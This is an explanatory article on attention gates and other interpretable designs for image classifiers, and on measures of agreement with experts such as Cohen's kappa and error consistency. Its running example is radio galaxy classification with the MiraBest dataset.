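# Using attention and other interpretable designs to make a classifier match expert categories

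## Expert categories and what it means for a classifier to match them

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. In many fields, specialists devised the classes before the program existed and sorted images into them by eye for decades. Radiologists do this with scans, and astronomers do it with the shapes of galaxies. A classifier for such a field learns from images that specialists have labelled, and people usually judge it by how well its answers match the specialists' labels.

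The main reason to automate the work is its volume. *The LOFAR Two-metre Sky Survey* (Shimwell, Hardcastle and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 13,667,877 radio sources over 88% of the northern sky, about three times as many as the survey's previous release. In *Source Finding and Characterisation for SKAO Science*, Pal, Manik and colleagues (2026) expect the first phase of the Square Kilometre Array, a much larger radio telescope, to detect tens to hundreds of millions. Hospitals face a similar backlog. In *We spend millions on NHS outsourcing while cancer patients are stuck waiting*, Harden, president of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, writes that nearly one million scan results took longer than a month to arrive in one year, and that the country is short of 2,300 radiologists.

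Most radio sources are too small or faint to classify by shape. *Revisiting the Fanaroff-Riley dichotomy and radio-galaxy morphology* (Mingo, Croston and colleagues, 2019) started from 318,520 sources in an early LOFAR catalogue and had 5,805 left to classify after cuts for type, distance, size and brightness. At that rate the newest catalogue would yield roughly 250,000, still too many for the few people qualified to inspect them. Astronomers do not expect to automate all of this work, though, and *Identification and Study of Irregular Radio Sources with SKA Continuum Surveys* (2026) still treats visual inspection as essential for rare and complex sources.

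### The Fanaroff-Riley classes

Radio galaxies make a good case to follow in detail, because the experts' categories are easy to state and surprisingly hard to apply. In a radio galaxy the central black hole drives two jets of charged particles in opposite directions. The jets, and the broad lobes they feed, glow at radio wavelengths and often reach far beyond the galaxy's stars. Fanaroff and Riley (1974), in *The morphology of extragalactic radio sources of high and low luminosity*, noticed that the positions of the bright and faint regions went together with the total luminosity of the source. They sorted 57 sources by a ratio, which Kembavi and Narlikar (1999), in *Fanaroff-Riley Classification*, define as follows:

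R = (distance between the brightest regions on opposite sides of the galaxy) ÷ (total extent of the source, out to the faintest contour on the map)

If R is below 0.5, the source is brightest near its centre and belongs to class FRI. Otherwise it is brightest towards its outer edges and belongs to class FRII. The usual explanation is that an FRII's jets stay fast all the way out and end in a compact bright patch called a hotspot, while an FRI's jets break up and slow down much closer to the galaxy, then fade. The link between class and luminosity has held up less well, since Mingo and colleagues found FRIIs up to a thousand times fainter than the old dividing line.

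Astronomers now mostly skip the ratio and judge by appearance. Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* that surveys with different resolution and sensitivity give inconsistent values of R. A more sensitive map picks up fainter outskirts, which increases the measured extent, the denominator of R. R then falls, and an FRII can be reclassified as an FRI without any change in the galaxy. *A Study of 3CR Radio Galaxies from z = 0.15 to 0.65* reports that values from different maps varied by 5–10%, which is enough to move a galaxy from 0.52 to 0.48.

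Even with better measurements, a program that applied the written definition perfectly would still disagree with the experts. Mingo and colleagues wrote a program that applied the 1974 rule separately to each side of a source. About 17% of the sources it classified as FRI did not have the shape of an FRI. Nineteen of them were "double-doubles", whose jets had stopped and restarted, leaving a bright young pair of lobes inside a faint old pair. The inner lobes are the brightest regions, so the rule gives FRI, although the jets do not slow down as an FRI's do. Another 180 were bright cores in a fuzzy halo, with no visible lobes or tails. The team removed all of these by hand, even though they met the written definition.

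Experts still classify by eye. For *Powerful Radio Sources in the Southern Sky* (2026), astronomers classified 264 sources by inspecting them visually and comparing angular sizes.

### MiraBest and the standing of its labels

One widely used set of such judgements began as a catalogue by Miraghaei and Best (2017), in *The nuclear properties and extended morphologies of powerful radio galaxies*. They inspected 1,329 sources in FIRST and NVSS, two surveys from the Very Large Array in New Mexico. FIRST has sharper images, while NVSS is more sensitive to faint, spread-out emission. They started from the 1974 rule, but the images often left the size of a source and the position of its peaks unclear, so labelling them needed "a degree of human interpretation". They therefore flagged each classification as secure or less certain. They labelled sources that looked like an FRI on one side and an FRII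 on the other as hybrids, and 40 sources fitted no class.

Porter and Scaife (2023), in *MiraBest*, turned the catalogue into a machine-learning dataset. They dropped 73 sources: the 40 unclassifiable ones, 28 too large for the frame, four that FIRST covered only in part, and one that was the only member of its subclass. That left 1,256 images of 150 by 150 pixels.

| Class | Confident | Uncertain | Total |
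|---|---|---|---|
| FRI | 397 | 194 | 591 |
| FRII | 436 | 195 | 631 |
| Hybrid | 19 | 15 | 34 |
| All | 852 | 404 | 1,256 |

Nearly a third of the labels are flagged "uncertain". Walls and colleagues note that the original catalogue does not explain the flag at length, and that the uncertain sources tend to be fainter than the confident ones but not much smaller. Buatthaisong, Slijepcevic and colleagues (2025), in *Radio Galaxy Zoo*, point out that Miraghaei and Best used both surveys to label the sources, whereas a network trained on MiraBest is given only the FIRST image. Some labels may therefore depend on faint emission that is missing from the network's input.

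Expert labels are judgements and can be wrong. Walls and colleagues, who had eight astronomers relabel MiraBest, give three reasons for caution: astronomers disagree with one another, they cannot check a label by viewing the galaxy from another side, and the classification scheme is a human interpretation of physics that nobody fully understands. A biopsy can sometimes show whether a radiologist was right, but astronomers have no equivalent test for the shape of a radio galaxy.

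Astronomers often disagree about how to classify a galaxy. Porter and Scaife describe a pair of catalogues whose compilers accepted a label only if at least two of three astronomers agreed on it. More than half of the 714 larger galaxies the compilers examined ended up with no class. Conventions also differ between datasets. MiraBest includes galaxies with bent tails in its FRI class, while Aniyan and Thorat gave them a separate class in an earlier dataset. A classifier trained on one dataset would score badly on the other even if everyone agreed on the facts about the galaxies.

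### How a network learns from labels

Most recent classifiers of radio galaxies are convolutional neural networks. Their basic element is a filter, a small grid of numbers, say three by three. The program lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the number that covers it, and adds up the nine products. Then it moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats. The resulting grid of sums, called a feature map, shows how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place in the image. For example, a filter with 8 in the middle and −1 in the other eight cells gives 0 on an evenly bright patch, and 8 when its centre lies on a single pixel of brightness 1 against black. Its feature map therefore picks out isolated bright points. Later layers apply filters to earlier feature maps, so they can detect larger and more complex patterns, such as a lobe with a bright tip.

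The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 for FRII and 0 for FRI become 0.88 and 0.12. The network's answer is the class with the larger number.

The filters typically start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. For each labelled image, the training program computes a loss, a single number that is small when the network's output fits the label. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the number the network assigns to the labelled class. In the example, that gives 0.13 if the experts said FRII and 2.13 if they said FRI. The program then shifts every filter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

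A network with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training images, so researchers keep some labelled images back as a test set. Porter and Scaife split MiraBest into eight batches of 157 images with a similar mix of classes, seven for training and one for testing. Each test galaxy therefore accounts for 0.6 of a percentage point of accuracy. Because the experts' labels serve as the right answers, accuracy on MiraBest is the rate of agreement with Miraghaei and Best.

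The loss includes the experts' labels but not which part of the image they considered or why, so a network can lower it using any feature that tends to accompany a class. Porter and Scaife anticipated one such shortcut. FRIIs are brighter than FRIs on average, so a network could sort many sources by peak brightness and ignore shape. It might score well on FIRST images but then, on another survey, label every source below some brightness an FRI. They therefore rescaled each image so that its darkest pixel is 0 and its brightest is 255. This removes that shortcut, but a high test score cannot show whether the network has found another.

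How experts assigned their labels matters more when a classifier extends those labels to many more galaxies. Buatthaisong and colleagues took a network pretrained on unlabelled images, fine-tuned it on 729 confident MiraBest labels, and applied it to a large catalogue. It classified 32,241 sources as FRI and 76,304 as FRII, or about 150 galaxies for every label. The team kept about 14,000 of these sources for analysis. Any habit the network learned from the original labellers could affect results across the catalogue.

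### Four ways to match an expert

The simplest sense of matching is decision agreement, which is how often the classifier and the experts assign the same class. Test accuracy measures only this agreement.

Error consistency measures how often two classifiers, one of which can be a person, get the same cases wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Suppose experts sort a hundred galaxies into two classes, FRI and FRII, and get five wrong. A network that misclassifies the same five agrees with the experts on all hundred, while one that misclassifies five others agrees with them on ninety. The two networks are equally accurate, but the first matches the experts better. It can't be used to find the experts' errors, however, because it repeats all of them.

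A classifier can also match experts on which parts of an image matter. Some networks contain attention gates, small modules that assign a weight to each location in the image's features and multiply the features there by that weight. The grid of weights for one image is its attention map, and region agreement is how closely that map overlaps the places experts mark or look at.

The most demanding sense is matching concepts, which requires the network's answer to depend on the properties an expert would cite, such as a hotspot at the end of a lobe. A network can use the same region of the image as an expert without meeting this requirement, because a hotspot has a position, a brightness and a texture, and only some of these matter to an astronomer.

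This example uses an invented galaxy and four imaginary networks, described below, each of which matches the experts in only one of the four respects. The galaxy's image contains two bright spots 70 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree on the sky) in a source 100 arcseconds long, so R is 0.7. The experts call it an FRII and cite the two hotspots near the ends of the lobes. The second network's case also assumes that a deeper image later reveals faint tails that extend the source's measured length to 160 arcseconds. R then drops to 0.44, which makes the galaxy an FRI under the 1974 rule, so the experts were wrong.

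| What determines the network's answer | Answer | Correct class | What it shares with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the empty sky, which happened to be stronger in the training images of FRIIs | FRII | FRII | The class |
| An unrelated source beside one lobe | Hybrid | FRI | Being wrong about this galaxy |
| The fine grain of the two bright spots, a trace of image processing | FRI | FRII | The region |
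| How far out the brightest emission lies, but measured on a neighbouring galaxy in the frame | FRI | FRII | The concept |

The second row works only because "hybrid" is a third possible answer. With two classes, two wrong answers about the same galaxy must be the same, and error consistency can be told apart from decision agreement only over a larger sample. The fourth row is more plausible than it may seem, because Porter and Scaife show MiraBest images in which the brightest source is not the labelled galaxy.

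### Plausible and faithful explanations

Suppose the first network in the table comes with a picture that highlights the two hotspots. An astronomer would probably accept it. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person. A faithful explanation shows what actually determined the model's output. This one doesn't, because the network based its answer on noise in the empty sky. A faithful picture would highlight blank patches around the galaxy. It would look absurd, but it would be far more useful because it would expose the fault before anyone applied the network to another survey.

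People can judge plausibility by looking. Judging faithfulness requires testing the network itself, such as by changing the highlighted region and checking whether the answer changes. The difference matters especially for attention maps. In *Attention-gating for improved radio galaxy classification*, Bowles, Scaife and colleagues (2020) favoured a design whose maps align with the regions an expert would attend to, but this alignment is evidence only of plausibility.

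## How an attention gate works

The radio galaxy network of Bowles and colleagues passes each MiraBest image through eleven convolutional layers. At three points it also shrinks the feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. The early layers produce a few large, detailed feature maps, and the last layer produces many small, coarse ones. Three attention gates use the coarse maps to help set the weight of each location in the detailed maps.

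| | Number of feature maps | Grid | Image pixels behind each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 3 | 6 | 150 × 150 | 7 × 7 |
| Gate 2 | 16 | 75 × 75 | 20 × 20 |
| Gate 1 | 32 | 37 × 37 | 46 × 46 |
| Coarse features, shared by all gates | 64 | 18 × 18 | 82 × 82 |

The last column follows from the layer sizes in the paper and shows why the gates need the coarse features. A patch seven pixels wide can contain a bright spot, but not enough of its surroundings to tell whether it is a galaxy's core, a hotspot at the end of a lobe or an unrelated source. A patch 82 pixels wide can include those surroundings because it covers more than half the width of the image.

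### From features to scores

Gate 1 takes in 32 detailed feature maps, so each location on its grid has a list of 32 numbers. Let x be these local features and g the coarse features. The gate first makes the two comparable with 1×1 convolutions. A 1×1 convolution replaces the list of numbers at each location with a new list, where each entry is a weighted sum of the old ones. It uses the same weights everywhere and ignores neighbouring locations. One such convolution, Θ, turns the 32 local numbers into 64, and another, Φ, turns the 64 coarse numbers into a new 64.

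The coarse grid is still too small, so the gate stretches it from 18 by 18 to 37 by 37, filling the gaps by interpolation. It then adds the two lists at each location and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A third 1×1 convolution, Ψ, reduces the 64 results to a single score. For the location in row j and column k, the score is

sⱼₖ = Ψ · ReLU(Θxⱼₖ + (Φg)′ⱼₖ) + b

where the prime stands for the stretching and b is a learned constant. A normalisation function turns the whole grid of scores into weights, which form the attention map. The gate then multiplies every local feature i at a location by the weight there:

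yᵢⱼₖ = aⱼₖ × xᵢⱼₖ

For example, suppose the same small bright spot appears at the end of a lobe and in empty sky. For simplicity, this example uses one intermediate number instead of 64. The local term is 2 at both locations, but the coarse term is 1 at the end of the lobe and −3 in empty sky. The sums are 3 and −1, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. With Ψ set to 1 and b to 0, the spot scores 3 at the end of the lobe and 0 in empty sky.

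A gate is small. Gate 1 has 6,209 adjustable numbers, and all three gates together have 15,939 of the network's 101,447. (One summary in the paper gives the gate's filters as 3×3, but its parameter counts fit only 1×1 filters, which is also what the text describes.)

### Where the design came from

The idea of scoring parts of an input and averaging them by weight came from machine translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built a network that writes a translation one word at a time. Before each word, it scores every word of the source sentence against the translation so far, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average. The translation so far acts as a query that determines which source words are relevant to the next word.

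Image classification has no natural query, because there is one image and one answer. Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn To Pay Attention*, used the network's own summary of the whole image instead. They tried two ways of scoring a list of local features ℓ against this summary g:

- the dot product, ⟨ℓ, g⟩, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results
- an additive score, ⟨u, ℓ + g⟩, where u is a learned list of weights

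They then normalised the scores with softmax. In the additive version, the query g is the same for every location, so it adds the same amount, ⟨u, g⟩, to every score. Softmax gives the same weights when all its inputs shift by the same amount, so the query cancels out and each location's weight depends only on the local features. The additive score still gave a lower error rate than the dot product in five of six like-for-like comparisons on two standard sets of small photographs.

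Schlemper, Oktay and colleagues (2018), in *Attention-Gated Networks for Improving Ultrasound Scan Plane Detection*, added the parts that let the coarse features affect the gate's output. Their task was to recognise 13 standard views in fetal ultrasound scans, where the structure that identifies a view can be a small part of a noisy image. They put separate weights on the local and coarse features and applied ReLU to the sum, so the effect of a local feature depends on the coarse features around it. They also replaced the single summary of the image with a coarse grid, so the query varies across the image. Bowles and colleagues adopted this form of the gate for radio galaxies.

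### Turning scores into weights

Bowles and colleagues compared four normalisations. The table applies them to two imaginary images, each with four locations. The scores differ widely in the first image and are almost equal in the second.

| Normalisation | Weight for a score s | Scores 0, 1, 2, 3 | Scores 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | eˢ ÷ (sum of eˢ over all locations) | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 | 0.246, 0.249, 0.251, 0.254 |
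| Sigmoid | 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ) | 0.50, 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.731, 0.733, 0.735, 0.737 |
| Range | (s − min) ÷ (max − min) | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
| Standardisation | (s − 0.5) ÷ 0.25 | −2, 2, 6, 10 | 2.00, 2.04, 2.08, 2.12 |

Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a larger weight at one location leaves less for the others. If one of gate 1's 1,369 locations scores 10 and all the others score 0, that location gets 94% of the weight. Schlemper and colleagues dropped softmax because it produced sparse maps that were too sensitive to small local changes.

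A sigmoid treats each location separately, so a map can be bright everywhere or dim everywhere. But it flattens out at high and low scores. At a score of 6, its slope is about a hundredth of its slope at 0, so training hardly changes the score any further. Schlemper and colleagues also had this problem, and settled on subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the sum, which turns the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 into 0, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50.

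Standardisation usually subtracts the mean of the data and divides by their spread. Here both constants are fixed in advance, so the function only multiplies each score by 4 and subtracts 2. Any score below 0.5 gets a negative weight, which reverses the sign of the features at that location. A negative weight is hard to interpret as a degree of attention, and this option was also the least accurate of the four.

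Bowles and colleagues chose range normalisation for their main network, despite a small loss of accuracy, because they found its maps the easiest to interpret. However, range normalisation always gives the lowest-scoring location 0 and the highest 1, however close their scores were, so strong contrast in a map doesn't necessarily mean that the scores differed much. As the table shows, scores of 1.00 to 1.03 give exactly the same map as scores of 0 to 3. A single extreme score can also shrink the differences between the others. With scores of 0, 1, 2 and 30, the middle two locations drop to 0.03 and 0.07.

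The contrast affects later computation because the gate multiplies the features by these weights. But a range-normalised gate cannot mark an image as containing nothing of interest, because it gives some location in every image the maximum weight. The only exception is when all the scores are identical, and then the formula divides by zero.

### From weighted features to a class

The network next adds up each weighted feature map over all its locations:

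fᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ yᵢⱼₖ

The sum runs over the rows j and columns k (the paper misprints these as i and k). The three gates have 32, 16 and 6 feature maps, which give 54 totals for the whole image. The network classifies the galaxy using only these totals.

The total measures how much of a pattern appeared in the weighted area but not where, which is a drawback when the classes depend on where the brightest regions lie. Information about position has to enter earlier, through the larger patterns in the local features or through the coarse features that help set the weights. The total also depends on the normalisation. If a feature has the value 5 at all four locations in the first example, its total is 5 under softmax and 10 under range normalisation. With range normalisation, a large highlighted area can produce a larger total than a small one, even if the pattern is equally strong in both.

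Aggregation turns the totals into two scores, one for FRI and one for FRII. Write fⁿ for the totals from gate n, and W and b for learned weights and constants. The four methods are:

- Mean: each gate has its own small classifier, Wₙfⁿ + bₙ, and the network averages their scores.
- Concatenation: the network joins the 54 totals into one list and applies a single classifier to it.
- Deep supervised: the network averages the three separate classifiers and the joint one.
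- Fine-tuned: a further classifier takes the six scores from the three separate classifiers and combines them with learned weights.

Suppose the three separate classifiers give FRII leads over FRI of 3, −1 and 1. Averaging them gives FRII a lead of 1. A fine-tuned layer that had learned to weight the gates by 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 would put FRI ahead by 0.4.

All four methods use only weighted sums and constants. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so the methods can represent exactly the same set of rules for turning 54 totals into two scores. They can differ only in which rule training arrives at and in what the gates learn during training. This is consistent with Schlemper and colleagues' finding that the aggregation method changed how the gates learned in the ultrasound network. In their work, "deep supervision" and "fine-tuning" referred to training procedures. Deep supervision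 scored the predictions at each scale as well as the joint prediction, while fine-tuning trained each scale separately before fitting a layer on top.

With fine-tuned aggregation, only 128 parameters come after the gates. Many image classifiers have most of their parameters in the final stage. For example, VGG16, a network from 2014, has 119 million of its 138 million there. Bowles, Bromley and colleagues (2021) explain in *E(2) Equivariant Self-Attention for Radio Astronomy* that the final stage is kept small because large layers after the gates could transform the features in complicated ways that the attention map would not show.

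### Whether the classifier can bypass the gates

An attention map can reveal something about a classification only if the classification depends on the gate. Jetley and colleagues ensured this by giving their classifier only the weighted features. Schlemper and colleagues relaxed this constraint. Their ultrasound network had gates on two layers, but it also averaged the coarsest feature maps and sent the result straight to the classifier. They reasoned that these features might be enough when fine detail was unnecessary.

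In such a network, the final layer can put all its weight on the ungated path. The gates would still produce maps, which might look sensible, but changing the maps would not change the answer. Schlemper and colleagues saw something close to this in training. When they trained a single classifier on the combined features from all scales, they found that the network learns the coarse features first and "quickly abandons the gating paths for finer scales". Training each scale separately before combining them was the most stable remedy. Even then, some fine-scale maps seemed to have learned nothing when the coarse features were enough to identify the view.

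The gated paths contributed in at least some of these networks. *Attention Gated Networks* (Schlemper, Oktay and colleagues, 2018), a longer account of the work, reports that adding them raised accuracy from 96.9% to 97.7% in the smallest version, but only from 97.9% to 98.0% in the largest, which had about sixteen times as many parameters. These figures don't show how much the network's answer for any one scan depended on the gates.

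Bowles and colleagues removed the ungated path. Their classifier receives only the 54 gated totals, so the coarse features can affect the class only through the weights they help to set. The class must therefore depend on the gates as a group, but not necessarily on every gate, because the final layer can still put nearly all its weight on one of them. For each galaxy, Bowles and colleagues usually show an unweighted average of the three gates' attention maps, so a gate that barely affects the class counts as much as one that strongly affects it.

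### What a gate learns from

Training adjusts the numbers in the gates along with the filters. For a single weight, the effect on the loss L is

∂L/∂aⱼₖ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂fᵢ) × xᵢⱼₖ

The left side is how much the loss changes when the weight at one location increases slightly. The right side multiplies each feature's strength at that location by how much the loss would change if the feature's total increased, then sums over all the features. Suppose one feature map picks out hotspots, and a larger total for it raises the FRII score. More weight on the hotspots then lowers the loss on a training image labelled FRII, so training raises the attention scores of similar places, while an image labelled FRI has the opposite effect.

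The process partly reinforces itself because the weights also scale the corrections that training sends back to earlier layers, so those layers learn mostly from places that already have high weights. In the CT scans that Schlemper and colleagues examined, the gates' maps started nearly uniform and gradually narrowed to the edges of organs.

An attention gate takes two sets of features computed from the image as input and learns only from the class labels. It receives no information about where experts look.

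A gate may still highlight the region an expert would use, because the useful evidence is often there. Schlemper and colleagues tested this by drawing boxes around the highlighted areas in ultrasound scans and comparing them with boxes around the anatomy. The overlap, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, averaged 0.73 for views of the kidneys but only 0.31 for the femur. Their explanation is that parts of a structure also appear in frames that don't count as a standard view, so those parts don't help to tell the classes apart. A gate learns to highlight whatever separates the classes in the training data, which can be a small part of what an expert would outline.

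### Gated pooling for sets of patches

Pathologists' microscope slides can contain billions of pixels, too many to process as one image. Software usually cuts a slide into patches, and often the only label is a diagnosis for the whole slide. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, designed a form of attention for this situation. A network turns each patch p into a list of features hₚ, and the method computes a weight for each patch and a weighted average z for the slide:

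aₚ = softmax over all patches of w · (tanh(Vhₚ) × sigmoid(Uhₚ))

z = Σₚ aₚhₚ

Here w, V and U are learned weights, and a final classifier uses only z. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It is nearly linear for small inputs, which limits the relationships it can capture, so Ilse and colleagues multiplied it by a sigmoid. They call this multiplication the gate, whereas in the radio galaxy network "gate" refers to the whole module that weights the features.

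The formula has no counterpart to the coarse features g. It scores each patch from that patch's contents alone, and the other patches affect its weight only through softmax, which makes the weights sum to 1. Shuffling the patches would therefore not change the result. This suits a slide where a few cancerous cells determine the diagnosis wherever they are, but it would work poorly for radio galaxies, whose class depends on how their parts are arranged.

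*Bridging the Modality Bottleneck in Pathology MIL through Molecularly Guided Feature Adaptation* (2026) describes the method as one of the most widely used baselines in pathology. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) notes that the method's attention maps commonly serve as visual explanations of a slide's classification. It also points out that researchers usually pick the patches with the highest weights after seeing the map, which makes an ordinary significance test on those patches invalid.

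### Self-attention in transformers

Transformers are the networks behind current language models and many image models. In their form of attention, set out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), each location produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares every query with every key and uses the results to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

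Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all locations, and d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d.

An attention gate gives each location one weight, so a 37 by 37 grid needs 1,369 weights, while self-attention gives one to every pair of locations and would need about 1.9 million. Self-attention also outputs a new list of features at every location, which a classifier still has to reduce to one answer. The image transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) adds an extra element to the set of patches and classifies from that element's output. Averaging the outputs of all the patches worked about equally well once the learning rate was adjusted. No single grid of weights in such a network corresponds directly to a gate's attention map. The 2021 follow-up to the radio galaxy work calls its gates "self-attention", although they give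 one weight per location.

The two mechanisms can also work together. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that softmax makes the weights in each unit of self-attention add up to a fixed total, even when nothing in the input is relevant. Language models often put much of that weight on the first word or word fragment of a text. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a sigmoid gate after self-attention, and the share of weight on that first item fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Large weights can thus be a by-product of the normalisation in both self-attention and a range-normalised gate.

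### Hard attention

The mechanisms described so far are forms of soft attention: they process the whole input and give every part some weight, even if it is close to zero. Hard attention selects a few small regions and ignores the rest. (Bowles and colleagues use "hard" for the translation method of Bahdanau and colleagues, which most other authors class as soft.)

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, built a network that takes in an image as a sequence of small crops, or glimpses. At each step it extracts features from the current glimpse and combines them with a running summary of the earlier ones. It uses the summary to compute a point in the image, then picks the next location at random from around that point. After a fixed number of glimpses it outputs a class. The network was tested on images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, using six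 glimpses of 8 by 8 pixels, which cover at most half the image. Its error rate was 1.29%, compared with 1.35% for a simple network that received the whole image.

Choosing locations at random makes training harder, because the loss doesn't directly show how a slightly different choice would have changed the result. Mnih and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. The network receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes choices more likely if they preceded a better-than-expected reward. Soft attention replaces the random choice with the average over all possible choices, which allows ordinary training to work, as *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) explains for a network that writes image captions.

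In return, hard attention gives a firmer guarantee about which parts of the image the network used. In the digit experiment, pixels outside every glimpse could not affect the answer. A zero weight in a soft gate is a weaker guarantee, because the coarse features and the features at neighbouring locations may depend on the same pixels. However, the glimpse locations don't show which property of the image mattered within a glimpse.

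In the network of Mnih and colleagues, the random spread of the glimpses was fixed. *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) widens the spread when the network's recent errors depart from their long-run average, so that it explores more when it is uncertain. EVA learns from class labels alone. Pan and colleagues use recorded human gaze only afterwards, to measure how closely the sequence of glimpses resembles a person's.

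## How agreement with experts is measured

Accuracy on MiraBest is the rate of agreement with Miraghaei and Best, and it depends on the mix of classes. Of the 833 galaxies confidently labelled FRI or FRII, 436 are FRIIs, so a program that labels every galaxy FRII without using the images agrees with the experts on 52% of them. In a survey where nine out of ten galaxies were FRIIs, the same program would agree on 90%.

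### Cohen's kappa

Psychologists and doctors have the same problem when two people rate the same cases. They often correct for it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement, pₒ, is the share of cases on which the two raters give the same answer. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the share on which they would match by chance if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to cases at random. It equals the product of the two raters' rates for each class, summed over all classes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when agreement is worse than chance.

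In both rows of this table, the experts and the network agree on 90% of the galaxies.

| Mix of answers, same for both raters | Observed | Expected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% FRI, 50% FRII | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10% FRI, 90% FRII | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The second kappa is lower because chance alone produces most of the agreement. A network can therefore have the same error rate in two surveys but very different kappas, which makes comparisons between datasets risky. The program that always predicts FRII gets a kappa of 0 on both mixes.

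Kappa treats the two raters alike and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, which suits radio galaxies.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used the same formula to compare mistakes. They replaced each answer with a record of whether it was right or wrong, then computed kappa on those records. If two classifiers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

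pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Take two classifiers that are each right on 90% of 1,000 images, so each makes 100 errors. By chance they would both be wrong on 10 images and both right on 810, which gives an expected agreement of 0.82. Now imagine that they are in fact both wrong on 40. Each has 60 further errors of its own, which leaves 840 images that both get right. The observed agreement is 0.88, and

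κ = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.33

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for two equally accurate classifiers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce the same overlap, if it gave the rest independently. In the example, the second classifier would copy a third of its answers from the first. It would copy about 33 of the first one's 100 errors and get about a tenth of the other 67 wrong too, for a total of about 40 shared errors.

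κ cannot reach 1 when two classifiers differ in accuracy. If one is right on 90% of images and the other on 70%, κ is at most 0.41, even when the less accurate classifier repeats every error the other makes. A low κ may therefore reflect only the difference in accuracy.

A classifier that is never wrong has an error consistency of 0 with any classifier that makes errors. The measure therefore can't usefully compare a network with Miraghaei and Best on MiraBest, where their labels serve as the right answers. They are never wrong by definition, so every imperfect network would score 0 against them. To measure whether a network shares an expert's errors, researchers need right answers from another source, such as a biopsy or the consensus of other experts.

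### What the measure found for networks and people

This difficulty does not arise with photographs of everyday objects, because the right label is known. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each person saw an image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. In one experiment, ten people classified 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

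| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

Two people's errors overlapped about as much as those of the two classifiers in the worked example. The networks' errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance, but heavily with each other's. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.080 against people, higher than either newer network. Among the 16 networks, those with better accuracy on ImageNet did not tend to make more human-like errors on these images or on line drawings, though they did on silhouettes.

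A low score for agreement on errors is easier to interpret than a high one. Two systems whose errors are unrelated are very unlikely to be using the same method, but systems that use different methods can still make the same errors. For example, a network and an astronomer might both misclassify a galaxy because the image is too faint to show its lobes.

Error consistency is also a noisy measure. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of people with 52 networks on distorted photographs, adding the confidence intervals that the original lacked. People still resembled one another more than any network resembled them, but the ranking of the networks was much less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any of several networks could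 have been second on this measure.

In their simulations, the 95% interval for κ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the earlier comparison. They recommend using at least 1,000 images that are hard enough that the classifiers are right about 75% of the time, and no more than 90%, so that there are enough errors to compare.

MiraBest's test set falls well short of this, with only 157 galaxies. Two networks with 90% accuracy would each make about 16 errors, and one more shared error would raise κ by 0.07, which is as large as ResNet-50's score against people.

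Newer networks have not closed the gap. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted 65 combinations of distortion type and strength by how much each lowered people's accuracy, so a blurred image and a noisy one were placed together if people found them equally hard. They left out distortions that reduced people to guessing, because guesses produce no shared pattern of errors.

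On mildly distorted images, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers did, even though the transformers are often more accurate on clear images. On severely distorted images, the transformers' errors were more human-like. CLIP and BLIP, which were trained on images paired with text, did well on both. None of the models came close to agreeing with people as much as people agree with one another. CLIP and BLIP are several years old, so these results may not hold for the strongest image models of 2026. The human data come from only four people per distortion, so the comparison between families of networks is more reliable than the ranking of any one model.

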